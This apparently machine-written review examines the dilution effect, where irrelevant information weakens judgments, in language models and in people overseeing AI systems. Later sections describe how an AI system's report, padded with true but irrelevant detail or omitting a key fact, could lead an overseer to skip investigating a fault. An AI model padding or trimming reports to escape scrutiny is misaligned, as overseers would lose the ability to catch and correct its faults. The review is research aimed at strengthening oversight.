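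Ghorbanpour and Fraser call this dilution, but failing to pick out a harmful sentence is more like overlooking a crucial figure in a 300-page filing. Their experiment can't show whether the model missed the sentence or noticed it and judged it less harmful. The models also wrongly listed more harmless sentences as harmful, partly because there were more harmless sentences to mislabel.

When Llama-3 judged the sentences in the hate speech collection one at a time, it called 71% of them hateful, although only 38% were. People in the ice cream experiments also overrated evidence when they saw it alone. In the long lists, Llama-3 flagged close to the true share of sentences. It may therefore have missed some hateful sentences because it had become less ready to flag anything. This made the overall share it flagged more accurate, but a safety team that wants to catch every harmful sentence would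 still catch fewer of them in a longer text.

### Does a padded case look less settled?

In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) came closer to the human effect by asking whether a medical case contained enough information for a decision. Doctors make many such decisions with scoring systems. One estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

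Some cases are settled even though facts are missing. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so nothing else can change the answer. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and history of strokes are unknown, could have anything from one to four points. Watanabe and colleagues call the first case determinable and the second undeterminable. In general, a case is determinable if

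lowest possible total ≥ threshold, or highest possible total < threshold

One test used 120 pairs of cases built from 15 scoring systems. In each pair, only one case had enough information to determine the score, and the model had to identify it. One case in each pair then received an irrelevant sentence, for example that the patient's mother had osteoarthritis. A physician had checked that these additions did not affect the score.

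To measure the effect, they subtracted one error rate from another:

attraction = error rate with the text added to the undeterminable case − error rate with it added to the determinable case

If the extra sentence only confuses a model, both error rates rise equally and attraction stays at zero. If the sentence makes a case look less settled, the model makes more errors when the determinable case has it and fewer when the other case does, so attraction is negative. Because the model must choose one of the two cases, it picks the one with the extra sentence (1 + attraction)/2 of the time, or half the time when attraction is zero.

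The table shows attraction, calculated from the published error rates, for two amounts of irrelevant text. The short addition is one sentence of about eight tokens, or pieces of words. The long addition makes the case about four times as long. "Reasoning" means the model could work through the problem before answering, with reasoning set to the highest level tested.

| Model | Short, no reasoning | Short, reasoning | Long, no reasoning | Long, reasoning |
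|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.17 | −0.01 | −0.34 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.68 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.34 | +0.03 | −0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.57 | −0.08 |

Without reasoning, all five models tended to avoid the padded case. GPT-5.5 picked it about 40% of the time after the short addition, and Qwen3.5-27B picked it only 16% of the time after the long one. The facts that settled the determinable case were still there, but the models treated them as less sufficient when an irrelevant sentence was added. Reading about a student's house plants affects people's judgments in much the same way.

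An ordinary accuracy test could have missed the effect or even suggested the opposite. Qwen3.5-27B's error rate fell from 34% to 10% when the long addition was put in the undeterminable case, so a researcher who padded only those cases would have concluded that irrelevant text helps.

The effects in the table are probably larger than they would be if a model rated one case by itself, because a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a complete change of answer. Without reasoning, the models got 34% to 43% of the unpadded pairs wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the choices must therefore have been nearly even, and superficial cues have the most influence on such choices. Watanabe and colleagues chose pairs partly because comparisons make such biases easier to detect. They did not ask how likely the patient was to be at high risk, which would have been the direct counterpart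 of predicting a grade.

Reasoning removed most of the effect. It may help because a model that adds up the points one by one has no item under which to count the mother's osteoarthritis. GPT-5.5 made so few mistakes at its highest reasoning level, two or three in 120, that a small remaining effect would be undetectable. For Opus 4.5, the long addition still had a statistically significant effect at the highest level, and at the lowest level its attraction was −0.18.

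It is uncertain how far this protection extends. Even the prompts with the long additions averaged only 267 tokens, less than a page, whereas a report on an AI system can be hundreds of times longer. The medical cases also had an explicit rule for which facts counted, which an overseer deciding whether a system's behaviour is suspicious does not have.

Relevant facts had the opposite effect. When the researchers added a fact that the scoring system used but that didn't settle the case, such as the patient's age, the models became more likely to call the case settled. Attraction was positive for every model at every level of reasoning, including 0.19 for Opus 4.5 at its highest level. The horse-race handicappers also grew more confident as they received more data that seemed useful. A report with many relevant facts but not the decisive one could therefore lead a model to stop asking questions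 too early.

### Do models state less confidence?

Researchers can also look for dilution by asking a model how sure it is. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and arithmetic, and had the models state their confidence along with their answers. Some prompts contained only the question, while others also included a passage that belonged to a different question. The irrelevant passage lowered average confidence in five of the six combinations of model and subject.

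| Model and subject | Confidence, question only | Confidence, irrelevant passage | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 85.1% | 71.4% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 74.0% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o, science | 92.5% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 91.5% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
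| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 92.4% | 89.0% | 24.0% | 19.5% |

Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on science and trivia questions by about as much as they lowered its accuracy, so the drop in confidence was justified. On trivia, GPT-4o was almost as accurate with the irrelevant passage as without it, but its confidence still fell, by just under four points. The researchers gave GPT-4o only 200 questions per subject.

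This is still not quite dilution, because the prompts with irrelevant passages contained no useful evidence for those passages to weaken, and the model could draw only on its training.

Kim and colleagues also tried passages from a different field, such as arithmetic solutions paired with science questions. These changed the models' confidence and accuracy less than passages from the same field did. Here too, plainly useless material seems to do less harm than material that might be relevant.

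Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, found that the small model Qwen3-8B barely responded to uninformative messages. The model used intensive-care records to estimate the chance that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers then gave it that estimate and a new message. In 4,545 cases, a message that there were no new measurements never changed the estimate. Repeating the old measurements changed it by an average of 0.74 percentage points, while worse measurements raised it by 16 to 45 points, depending on how much worse they were.

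This is a weak test because the message said that it contained nothing new. *Fooling Yourself* reports that people go wrong much less often when an uninformative clue is labelled as such. The model could also just repeat the earlier estimate, which was in the prompt along with an instruction to keep or revise it.

That earlier estimate itself had a strong influence. In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang replaced it with numbers they chose and left the patient's measurements unchanged. Raising the number from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points. The number revealed nothing about the patient, though the model could not have detected this. So uninformative material that looks like somebody's conclusion can pull a judgment toward that conclusion rather than toward the middle.

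In a test with the model's real earlier estimates, Zeng and Zhang warned the model that the previous assessment might be wrong or out of date. With the warning, the new estimates moved 1.3 points less toward the old ones but were slightly less accurate.

### What happens inside a model?

Researchers can trace how an irrelevant sentence affects a language model's calculation, which they can't do with an auditor. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues did this with five older models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. They put various texts before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the score each model gave to "Berlin" as the next word.

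| Text placed in front | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the score almost as much as a false statement about the capital did. The scores are logarithmic, so if the scores of all other words stay the same, a drop of 2.3 divides the odds of "Berlin" by about 10, and a probability of 90% becomes 47%. In practice the other scores change too, so the probability may fall by more or less than this. Still, the drop in score resembles dilution more than a count of wrong answers does, because support for the right answer weakens although nothing in the text favours another capital.

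The explanation that Kukreja and colleagues propose involves attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to the point where it predicts the next one. Each head gives every earlier word a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

output = Σαₚvₚ, where Σαₚ = 1

Here αₚ is the weight of word p and vₚ is what that word contributes. The formula is a weighted mean, like Anderson's formula for human judgments. If an added sentence about computers receives 40% of a head's weight, and the other words keep their relative weights, those words contribute 60% of what they did before.

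Something like the dilution effect seems to occur in a small group of attention heads called intrusion heads. When the irrelevant sentence about computers appears, these heads shift part of their attention to it and begin to promote words connected with computers. The sentence's own contribution has almost no direct effect on the score for "Berlin". "Berlin" loses support mainly because the sentence takes weight away from the rest of the text, including the relevant words "capital" and "Germany".

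The resemblance to averaging suggests, but doesn't show, that models judge evidence as people do. An attention head can give an irrelevant word a weight close to zero, and the model adds the outputs of many heads together, so the whole model doesn't have to average even though each head does. Kukreja and colleagues also traced the mechanism in simple tasks such as completing a fact, not in judgments of risk or character.

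Preventing about ten of these attention heads, or 1% of the total, from reading the added material restored 57% of the accuracy that four of the models had lost on arithmetic, general knowledge and medical questions. The models still made good use of helpful passages. The method doesn't detect irrelevance, so someone had to specify which part of the text to block.

In a more drastic step, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the point of prediction with the state from a run without the irrelevant text. This restored an average of 97.6% of the lost accuracy. The method helps locate the damage, but it is not a useful remedy because it requires a run without the irrelevant text, which would make the repair unnecessary.

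### Testing models on the human tasks

No published study yet seems to have given language models the tasks on which people showed dilution. Researchers could do this inexpensively by asking a model to predict Robert's grades from his study hours, asking again in a new conversation that also mentions his tennis and cheerfulness, and repeating this many times. They would need to change the details, because the original experiments are famous enough to be in models' training text, and a model might recognise them and give the textbook answer. Shanteau's bead task would be especially useful, since the correct probability is known and new sequences are easy to make.

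*Hearsay or Fact?* cites a comparison with people in which models that reason before answering rarely gave probabilities in the middle of the scale and leaned toward the two ends. If a model gives 95% whatever it reads, its stated probability could hide a real loss of support for the conclusion. Researchers could avoid this problem by using evidence that justifies a moderate probability, or by measuring how often the model's answer changes over many runs.

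The choice of model also matters. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and neither is its maker's latest. The arithmetic, legal and attention-head results come from even older models, most of which answered without extended reasoning, so those results are a poor guide to how a current model would read a report.

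## Could padding an AI system's report weaken a human overseer's response?

People often have the final say over an AI system's work, even when models do some of the reading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 74% of 86 deployed agents relied mainly on people to evaluate them. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. An overseer decides whether to act on what a system has done, often based on the system's own report. Padding is true but irrelevant material in that report, whether or not anyone added it on purpose.

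### The argument

Suppose that an AI system has spent the night updating a company's customer records. In the morning an overseer reads its report and decides whether to investigate. Padding could weaken the overseer's response as follows:

1. The report contains a fact that points to a serious fault, such as that the system switched off a backup before it started.
2. Every other sentence is true but has no bearing on whether there is a fault.
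3. The overseer reads the whole report and could repeat the key fact afterwards.
4. The irrelevant sentences still make a fault seem less likely than the key fact alone would have done.
5. The overseer's estimate ends up too low to justify an investigation, so nothing happens.

The report contains no lies and leaves nothing out, so a check for false or missing statements would find nothing wrong with it.

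The most doubtful claim is that irrelevant sentences lower the estimate. In the large replication, they had no average effect on predictions of students' grades. But minor side effects did make a drug's serious ones seem less severe. That finding may be more relevant here, because a report that lists a serious problem among trivial ones resembles a drug advertisement more than a description of a student.

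### A worked example

Suppose that 2% of reports come from systems with a serious fault, and that the key fact has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a fault. The overseer investigates when the probability of a fault is above 20%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault are

(0.02/0.98) × 20 ≈ 0.41

which is a probability of 29%, so the overseer should investigate.

The key fact has moved the estimate by 27 points, from 2% to 29%. Among Tetlock and Boettger's students who did not have to justify their predictions of grades, irrelevant details shrank the distance from the average to 55% of its size. If padding shrank the overseer's move by as much, the estimate would be

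2% + (0.55 × 27%) ≈ 17%

and the overseer would do nothing.

This example is only an illustration, because the 55% comes from a small experiment whose result failed to replicate. With these numbers, padding changes the decision only if it removes more than a third of the shift in the overseer's judgment.

The effect of padding also depends on how strong the key fact is. The overseer investigates if the fact's likelihood ratio is above about 12 without padding, or above about 26 with it, so padding changes the decision only for facts between those two values. A fact with a ratio of 200 gives a probability of 80% alone and 45% with padding, and the overseer investigates in both cases.

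The range would be wider if padding reduced the weight the overseer gave the evidence rather than the final probability. If it cut the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to 55% of its original value, a ratio of 20 would count as about 5 and the estimate would be about 10%. The overseer would then ignore facts with ratios up to about 95.

Padding could also correct an overreaction. An overseer who would say 40% after reading only the key fact would say 23% after reading the padded report. That is closer to the correct 29%, and the overseer would still investigate.

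Irrelevant material pulls judgments toward whatever people treat as neutral, which the calculation assumes is 2%. Padding can therefore raise an estimate, as it did when Perry's accountants rated the risk of a low-risk client. If overseers take an uninformative sentence to mean that a fault is as likely as not, padding will push 29% up toward 50%. It will lower the estimate only if they take the sentence as a sign that the system is ordinary, and so probably sound. This seems more likely for people who read many reports and find few faults.

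### If the overseer misses the key fact

Now suppose that padding hides the key fact instead. The overseer notices it only 60% of the time, but gives it full weight when they do. The estimate is then 29% if they notice it and 2% if they don't, and the average is

(0.6 × 29%) + (0.4 × 2%) ≈ 18%

This is almost the same as the 17% from dilution, but the consequences are different. The table shows what happens to 100 reports that contain the key fact, 29 of which come from faulty systems.

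| Effect of the padding | Overseer's estimate | Reports investigated | Faulty systems investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 100 | 29 |
| The fact loses weight | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| The overseer misses the fact 40% of the time | 29% or 2% | 60 | About 17 |
| Both | 17% or 2% | 0 | 0 |

A second reader working independently would raise the chance that someone notices the fact from 60% to 84%. The second reader doesn't help if both readers notice the fact but give it too little weight.

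Real readers may miss more than this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. A plainly stated fact should be easier to spot than a flaw in an argument, but only if people read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not read every AI explanation in detail, although the researchers had assumed they would.

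Readers can also miss things because they sensibly chose to look elsewhere. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) mathematically models a person for whom gathering information takes effort. In one example, AI advice usually makes a routine, low-stakes category look more likely. The person then puts less effort into telling three high-stakes categories apart and classifies worse overall. A report full of routine matters might redirect an overseer's effort in the same way.

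### Seeing how a model works

No published experiment seems to have tested whether overseers judge a fault less likely when an alarming fact is accompanied by irrelevant sentences than when it appears alone. Researchers have mostly counted the errors that people miss when they check AI output.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. One apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom, so the model's price was much too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices and 750 new participants.

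The formula shows why extra bathrooms inflate the price, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that its detail overwhelmed people, who then overlooked the odd layout. Two further experiments fit this explanation. When people estimated the prices themselves before learning about the model, seeing the formula made no significant difference. In an experiment with 800 people, a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms also essentially removed the difference.

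People seem more likely to have missed the layout than to have noticed it and given it too little weight, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred what people had noticed from the prices they gave. The message also asked people to consider the layout, so it could have made them give more weight to something they had already noticed. The formula explained the number people were judging, so it was not padding.

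### Do longer explanations hide errors?

In one set of experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people judged how likely it was that answers from older language models were right. Each answer came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one, or only a statement of the model's confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would rate the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of confidence, compared with 50% for guessing.

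Here extra text strengthened a belief, which is the opposite of dilution. Extra text could still weaken an overseer's response if it supports the conclusion that all is well. Counting missed errors in an experiment can't show whether overseers gave less weight to the bad news, as in dilution, or more weight to the good news because the explanation was persuasive.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which irrelevant length and persuasion had different effects. The researchers asked 162 people to check an AI tool's answers about three science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from a model told to justify the answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the other averages, assuming that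 exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Material for checking | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% |

Most of an article is irrelevant to any one answer, but having the full article slowed people down without reducing their overall accuracy. People worked fastest with the explanation but missed the most errors. This counts against the idea that irrelevant material is the main danger. However, these people knew which claim they were checking and could search the article for it. An overseer who doesn't know what kind of fault to look for can't skip irrelevant material as easily.

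Explanations don't always hide errors. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult exam questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Adding the model's reasoning to the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76%, but of wrong answers only from 53% to 55%. Adding an explanation written to defend the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers to 58%. With 25 people per group, the small increases for wrong answers could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that seeing a model's reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, which is stronger than their figures suggest.

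Other studies found that explanations can hurt or help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations helped people recover from the AI's errors on questions from the US law school admission test, raising the recovery rate from 27.5% to 47.5%. Those questions test reasoning from a short text, which readers can use to check the explanation. Extra material may help when readers can use it to test the answer, but hurt when they have to take it on trust.

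A moderate length may be best, though the evidence is limited. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that people caught wrong AI outputs 25% of the time when the outputs were short, 54% when they were medium length and 31% when they were long. But the study had only 24 participants and seven wrong outputs, each shown at only one length, so a few easy or difficult questions could have produced the pattern. The longest output was only 150 words.

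### Long records of an agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent. Many found its record of actions wordy and repetitive, and they missed small errors that made the result wrong. When they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

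The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a new study, 12 people found errors faster with the display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. If wordiness had been the main reason people missed errors, a clearer display should also have improved accuracy, although a study this small could easily fail to detect a modest improvement.

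Overseers may also struggle to tell which parts of a record matter. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered multiple-choice questions about which steps in a model's written reasoning had influenced other steps. They averaged 29% correct, and nobody scored above 50%. A sentence that looks like padding may have shaped what the system did, so an overseer can't safely ignore everything that seems irrelevant.

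### How real oversight differs from the laboratory

In most of these experiments, at least 30% of the AI's outputs were wrong, so people had good reason to stay alert. Overseers who find a serious fault in one report out of 50 have less reason to do so, and their attention may drift.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied repeated checking in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. People missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

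In two other tasks, the tests failed visibly. When a hidden defect came immediately afterwards, people caught it in 12 of 24 cases, but when a faultless task came in between, they caught it in only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, but it suggests that a visible failure may not keep an overseer alert for long. Feedback may have a more lasting benefit. People caught 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their earlier work. Overseers rarely get such feedback, because a fault they miss may never be discovered.

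Expertise helped too. Beginners caught 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six doctors deleted an invented procedure from an AI-written draft, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. That is weak evidence because it involves only one invented item. Both studies also concern recognising errors, and an expert who recognises a warning sign could still give it too little weight.

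Professionals can also respond to extra material by taking longer. In a randomised trial reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), engineers took longer to review code when they also saw AI-written fixes, because they felt responsible for checking those too. But reviewers have limited time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median amount of code from regular contributors rose by 183%, while human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines.

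Fewer comments may mean that reviewers paid less attention or that they found less to criticise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for defects that reviewers at a company had missed. Programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than fixing more mistakes. The data linked changes to fixes only loosely, so this is weak evidence that lighter review did no harm.

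Unlike most participants in dilution experiments, an overseer may also distrust the writer. In *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, the software company Atlassian reports its own experiment, in which 903 office workers reviewed a proposal with two basic flaws. They were less likely to spot the flaws when AI had polished the text, but labelling it an early draft almost eliminated this effect. Expecting flaws seems to help people find them. A suspicious overseer might even treat padding as evasive, as the buyer of the house with the cracked beam might, unless every AI report is equally long.

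Finally, some facts are clear enough to act on by themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants readily identified the defects that made the tests fail. A comment explained what was wrong, and they could not hand in the work until the tests passed, so they had no need to estimate a probability. An overseer who read that a system had deleted the customer records would not need to estimate one either, however many true sentences surrounded that fact. Padding is more likely to weaken the response to ambiguous information, such as a report that the system switched off a backup for no stated reason.

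### Padding with and without intent

There is good evidence that AI systems write at length even without any sign of an intention to mislead. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that bug reports written with AI involvement had a median length of 2,573 characters, compared with 1,636 for other reports. One detailed AI-generated report claimed several security flaws, and someone had to read it to find that it relied on incorrect assumptions about the program.

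Longer reports are not always padded. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, AI-written summaries of hospital stays were 25% longer than those by doctors. Senior doctors judged the AI summaries, after editing, to be about as concise as the doctors' summaries and more complete, though with slightly more invented content. Some of the extra length was useful, so cutting every AI report to the length of a human one could remove facts that an overseer needs.

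Training could encourage padding even if nobody wants it. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters have more confidence in longer answers, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants did, they may reward length that adds nothing. The model would then learn to pad its reports, including those that contain bad news.

None of these studies shows a model padding a report to make an overseer less concerned. The nearest evidence is about omission. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) put hints into questions and ran more than 9,000 tests on 11 models. The models almost never mentioned the hints in their explanations, but acknowledged noticing them when asked directly. Omitting a fact is different from burying it in irrelevant detail, and these omissions don't prove an intention to deceive.

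A system that wanted to avoid an investigation would usually find it simpler to leave out the key fact. Padding would make more sense if the system had to disclose the fact, like a company that must tell investors about a lawsuit, or if it expected someone to find the fact anyway.

The two kinds of padding might also differ in content. A thorough report is likely to include many plainly useless details, while a writer who wanted to mislead could choose details that seem relevant, which people find harder to ignore.

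## What keeps a decisive fact from losing its weight?

The surest protection against dilution would be to remove irrelevant facts before anyone judges the report. In Kemmelmeier's experiments, dilution disappeared when people first removed the useless facts, but not when they only sorted them from the useful ones. But someone has to know which facts are useless, and an overseer may have good reasons to want the full report. Researchers have also looked for ways to help people who read everything. Experience and moderate time pressure seem to protect some auditors, but an organisation can't easily supply either. It could more easily provide a different question or a better tool.

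### Asking how many instead of how likely

Eilifsen and colleagues tested whether thinking in frequencies reduces the dilution effect in auditors. Some participants estimated how many of 100 similar clients were committing fraud, while others estimated the probability that a single client was. The researchers expected frequencies to make the reasoning easier, leaving people more attention to screen out irrelevant facts.

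Both groups read about an audit firm that compares its clients with a profile of fraudulent companies. In the frequency version, the profile matched 8 of 10 fraudulent clients and 95 of 990 honest ones. Readers can see fairly easily that 8 of the 103 matching clients, or about 8%, are fraudulent. The probability version gave almost the same information in percentages, which take more work to combine.

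Participants then read three warning signs and made an estimate. One sign was that the client's accounting staff had tried to limit the auditors' access to information. On the next page, participants read three supposedly nondiagnostic facts and made a second estimate. These facts were all favourable to the client, all neutral or all unfavourable. The analysis included 108 people, 70 of them practising auditors and the rest auditing students.

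| Added facts | Frequency group, before and after | Change in points | Probability group, before and after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 25.7%, 17.4% | −8.3 | 69.7%, 44.3% | −25.4 |
| Neutral | 29.2%, 20.9% | −8.3 | 47.7%, 42.5% | −5.2 |
| Unfavourable | 42.4%, 47.5% | +5.1 | 62.4%, 62.4% | 0.0 |

Averaged over the three kinds of fact, estimates fell by 3.8 percentage points in the frequency group and 10.2 in the probability group. The difference was significant only in a one-tailed test and came mainly from the favourable facts. With neutral facts, the frequency group's estimates fell slightly more than the probability group's.

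The frequency group's average estimate also had less room to fall. It was 26% before people received the favourable facts, compared with 70% in the probability group. The two estimates then fell by similar proportions, 32% and 36%. Frequencies may have lowered people's answers in general without reducing dilution much.

The result also depends on which participants are included. Of the 174 people who completed the experiment, the researchers excluded 58 who did not regard all three warning signs as pointing to fraud and 8 who thought that all three added facts did. When they used the strictest rule, keeping only the 63 people who had classified every fact as intended, the average falls were 7.1 and 12.9 points, and the difference was no longer significant. It was significant, again in a one-tailed test, when they ignored the direction of each change. But that measure treats a rise in suspicion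 the same as a fall, so it shows how much people changed their minds, not how much the added facts diluted their judgments.

A more basic problem is that the favourable facts may have been relevant. One was that the client had an internal audit department that reported to a committee of the board, and another was that management investigated departures from its own controls. The researchers chose the facts by asking seven audit managers whether each one pointed to fraud. The managers would also answer no for a fact that pointed to honesty, so such a fact could be classed as nondiagnostic. It could be reasonable to lower an estimate of fraud after learning that a company investigates its own lapses.

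The second experiment used facts with a much weaker connection to fraud, such as a fall in the client's property taxes or a change of advertising agency. It included 110 people, 82 of them practising auditors with an average of more than eight years' experience. This time the added facts hardly changed the average estimate, which rose by 0.9 points with frequencies and 1.1 with probabilities.

Eilifsen and colleagues still count this experiment as support for using frequencies, because favourable facts lowered the frequency group's estimates by 0.5 points and raised the probability group's by 0.9. But a rise in suspicion after favourable facts isn't dilution, so frequencies had no dilution to reduce. Together, the two experiments are weak evidence that asking "how many out of 100?" would help an overseer give a decisive fact its full weight.

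### Considering the opposite

*The Effects of Information Type and Thinking Purpose on Dilution Effect* (2004), published in Chinese, found that instructing people to consider the opposite of their judgment eliminated the dilution effect. Four other instructions did not eliminate it. One led people to expect to explain their judgment to others, one had them try to be unbiased, one linked the judgment to their own values, and one linked it to the impression they would make.

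It makes sense that the other instructions failed. Having to explain a judgment did not protect students or auditors in earlier experiments, and people who try to be unbiased still have to work out which facts are biasing them. The researchers suggest that considering the opposite gives people a second reference point for correcting their first judgment.

Imagining the student getting high grades as well as low ones might also lead people to something like the likelihood ratio, because they can then see that the house plants fit both outcomes equally well.

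The success of one instruction out of five could easily be chance. If dilution were equally strong under all five instructions, and the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting it each time, there would still be a 67% chance of missing it under at least one. The result needs a replication that tests this instruction alone, with a large group.

It is also unclear what "the opposite" means for an overseer. If the padding has reassured them, the opposite is that the system has a serious fault, and considering that should make them look at the key fact again. But if the key fact has just alarmed them, the opposite is that all is well, and the padding will make that easy to imagine. It would be safer to tell overseers to consider both possibilities every time.

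Yang's (2017) master's thesis in Taiwan, *The effects of construal level on dilution effect*, examined how concrete the information was. Dilution did not occur when people were thinking concretely and both the useful and the useless information were concrete. Yang explains the results by whether the information matched people's way of thinking. But the useless information was always concrete, and dilution occurred whenever the useful information was abstract, however people were thinking. This suggests a simpler explanation, that a concrete detail takes more weight from an abstract statement than from a concrete one. If so, a report should state that the system switched off the backup at 2 a.m., rather than that it departed from data protection procedures.

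### Checklists

Wood found that audit seniors with a fraud checklist seemed to show more dilution than those without one, although several researchers had earlier proposed decision aids as a cure. The effect was uncertain, but it agrees with an experiment Pincus published in 1989. When the case involved fraud, auditors who used a questionnaire about warning signs rated the risk of fraud lower than those who didn't. The questionnaire made no significant difference when there was no fraud.

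The seniors used Wood's checklist to mark whether each of 19 risk factors was present, then rated the overall risk however they liked. The checklist may therefore have helped them notice warning signs without controlling how they combined those signs with everything else they had read, which is the step where dilution happens.

Wood suggests that a senior could complete the checklist and leave the rating to a more experienced manager, or that the checklist could calculate the rating from the ticks. The second change would make dilution impossible in principle, because a cancelled staff holiday has no box, so it can't affect the total. Nobody seems to have tested whether either change reduces dilution. A calculated score would also ignore any real warning sign that the checklist's designers hadn't thought of, and the person ticking the boxes can still make mistakes.

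### ChatGPT as an aid for auditors

Removing irrelevant information worked in Kemmelmeier's experiments, and an AI model could do the removing. Sari and Noviyanti (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Fraud Risk Assessment in Auditing* that ChatGPT neutralised dilution among 66 Indonesian auditors. The auditors rated a fictitious client's risk of fraud from 1 to 10. One group read only relevant information, such as the client's debts and cash flow, while the other also read supposedly irrelevant facts. Both groups then reviewed the risk with ChatGPT's help.

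| Information | Number of auditors | Rating without ChatGPT | Rating with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 35 | 8.00 | 8.91 |
| Relevant and irrelevant | 31 | 6.42 | 7.97 |
| Difference | | 1.58 | 0.94 |

Because the remaining difference of 0.94 was not significant, Sari and Noviyanti conclude that ChatGPT removed the dilution effect. But they used a stricter test here than the one they first used to show dilution without ChatGPT. Under the first test, the difference with ChatGPT would be significant too. Answers also varied less with ChatGPT, so the difference barely shrank in standard deviations, from 0.69 to 0.63.

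The gap in points shrank, but there are other explanations. ChatGPT raised the ratings of both groups, and the first group's average of 8.91 was close to the top of the scale, which left little room to rise further. The same 66 people also seem to have made both sets of ratings, although the paper describes separate groups. Looking at the case again might have changed their answers even without ChatGPT, and no group did that unaided.

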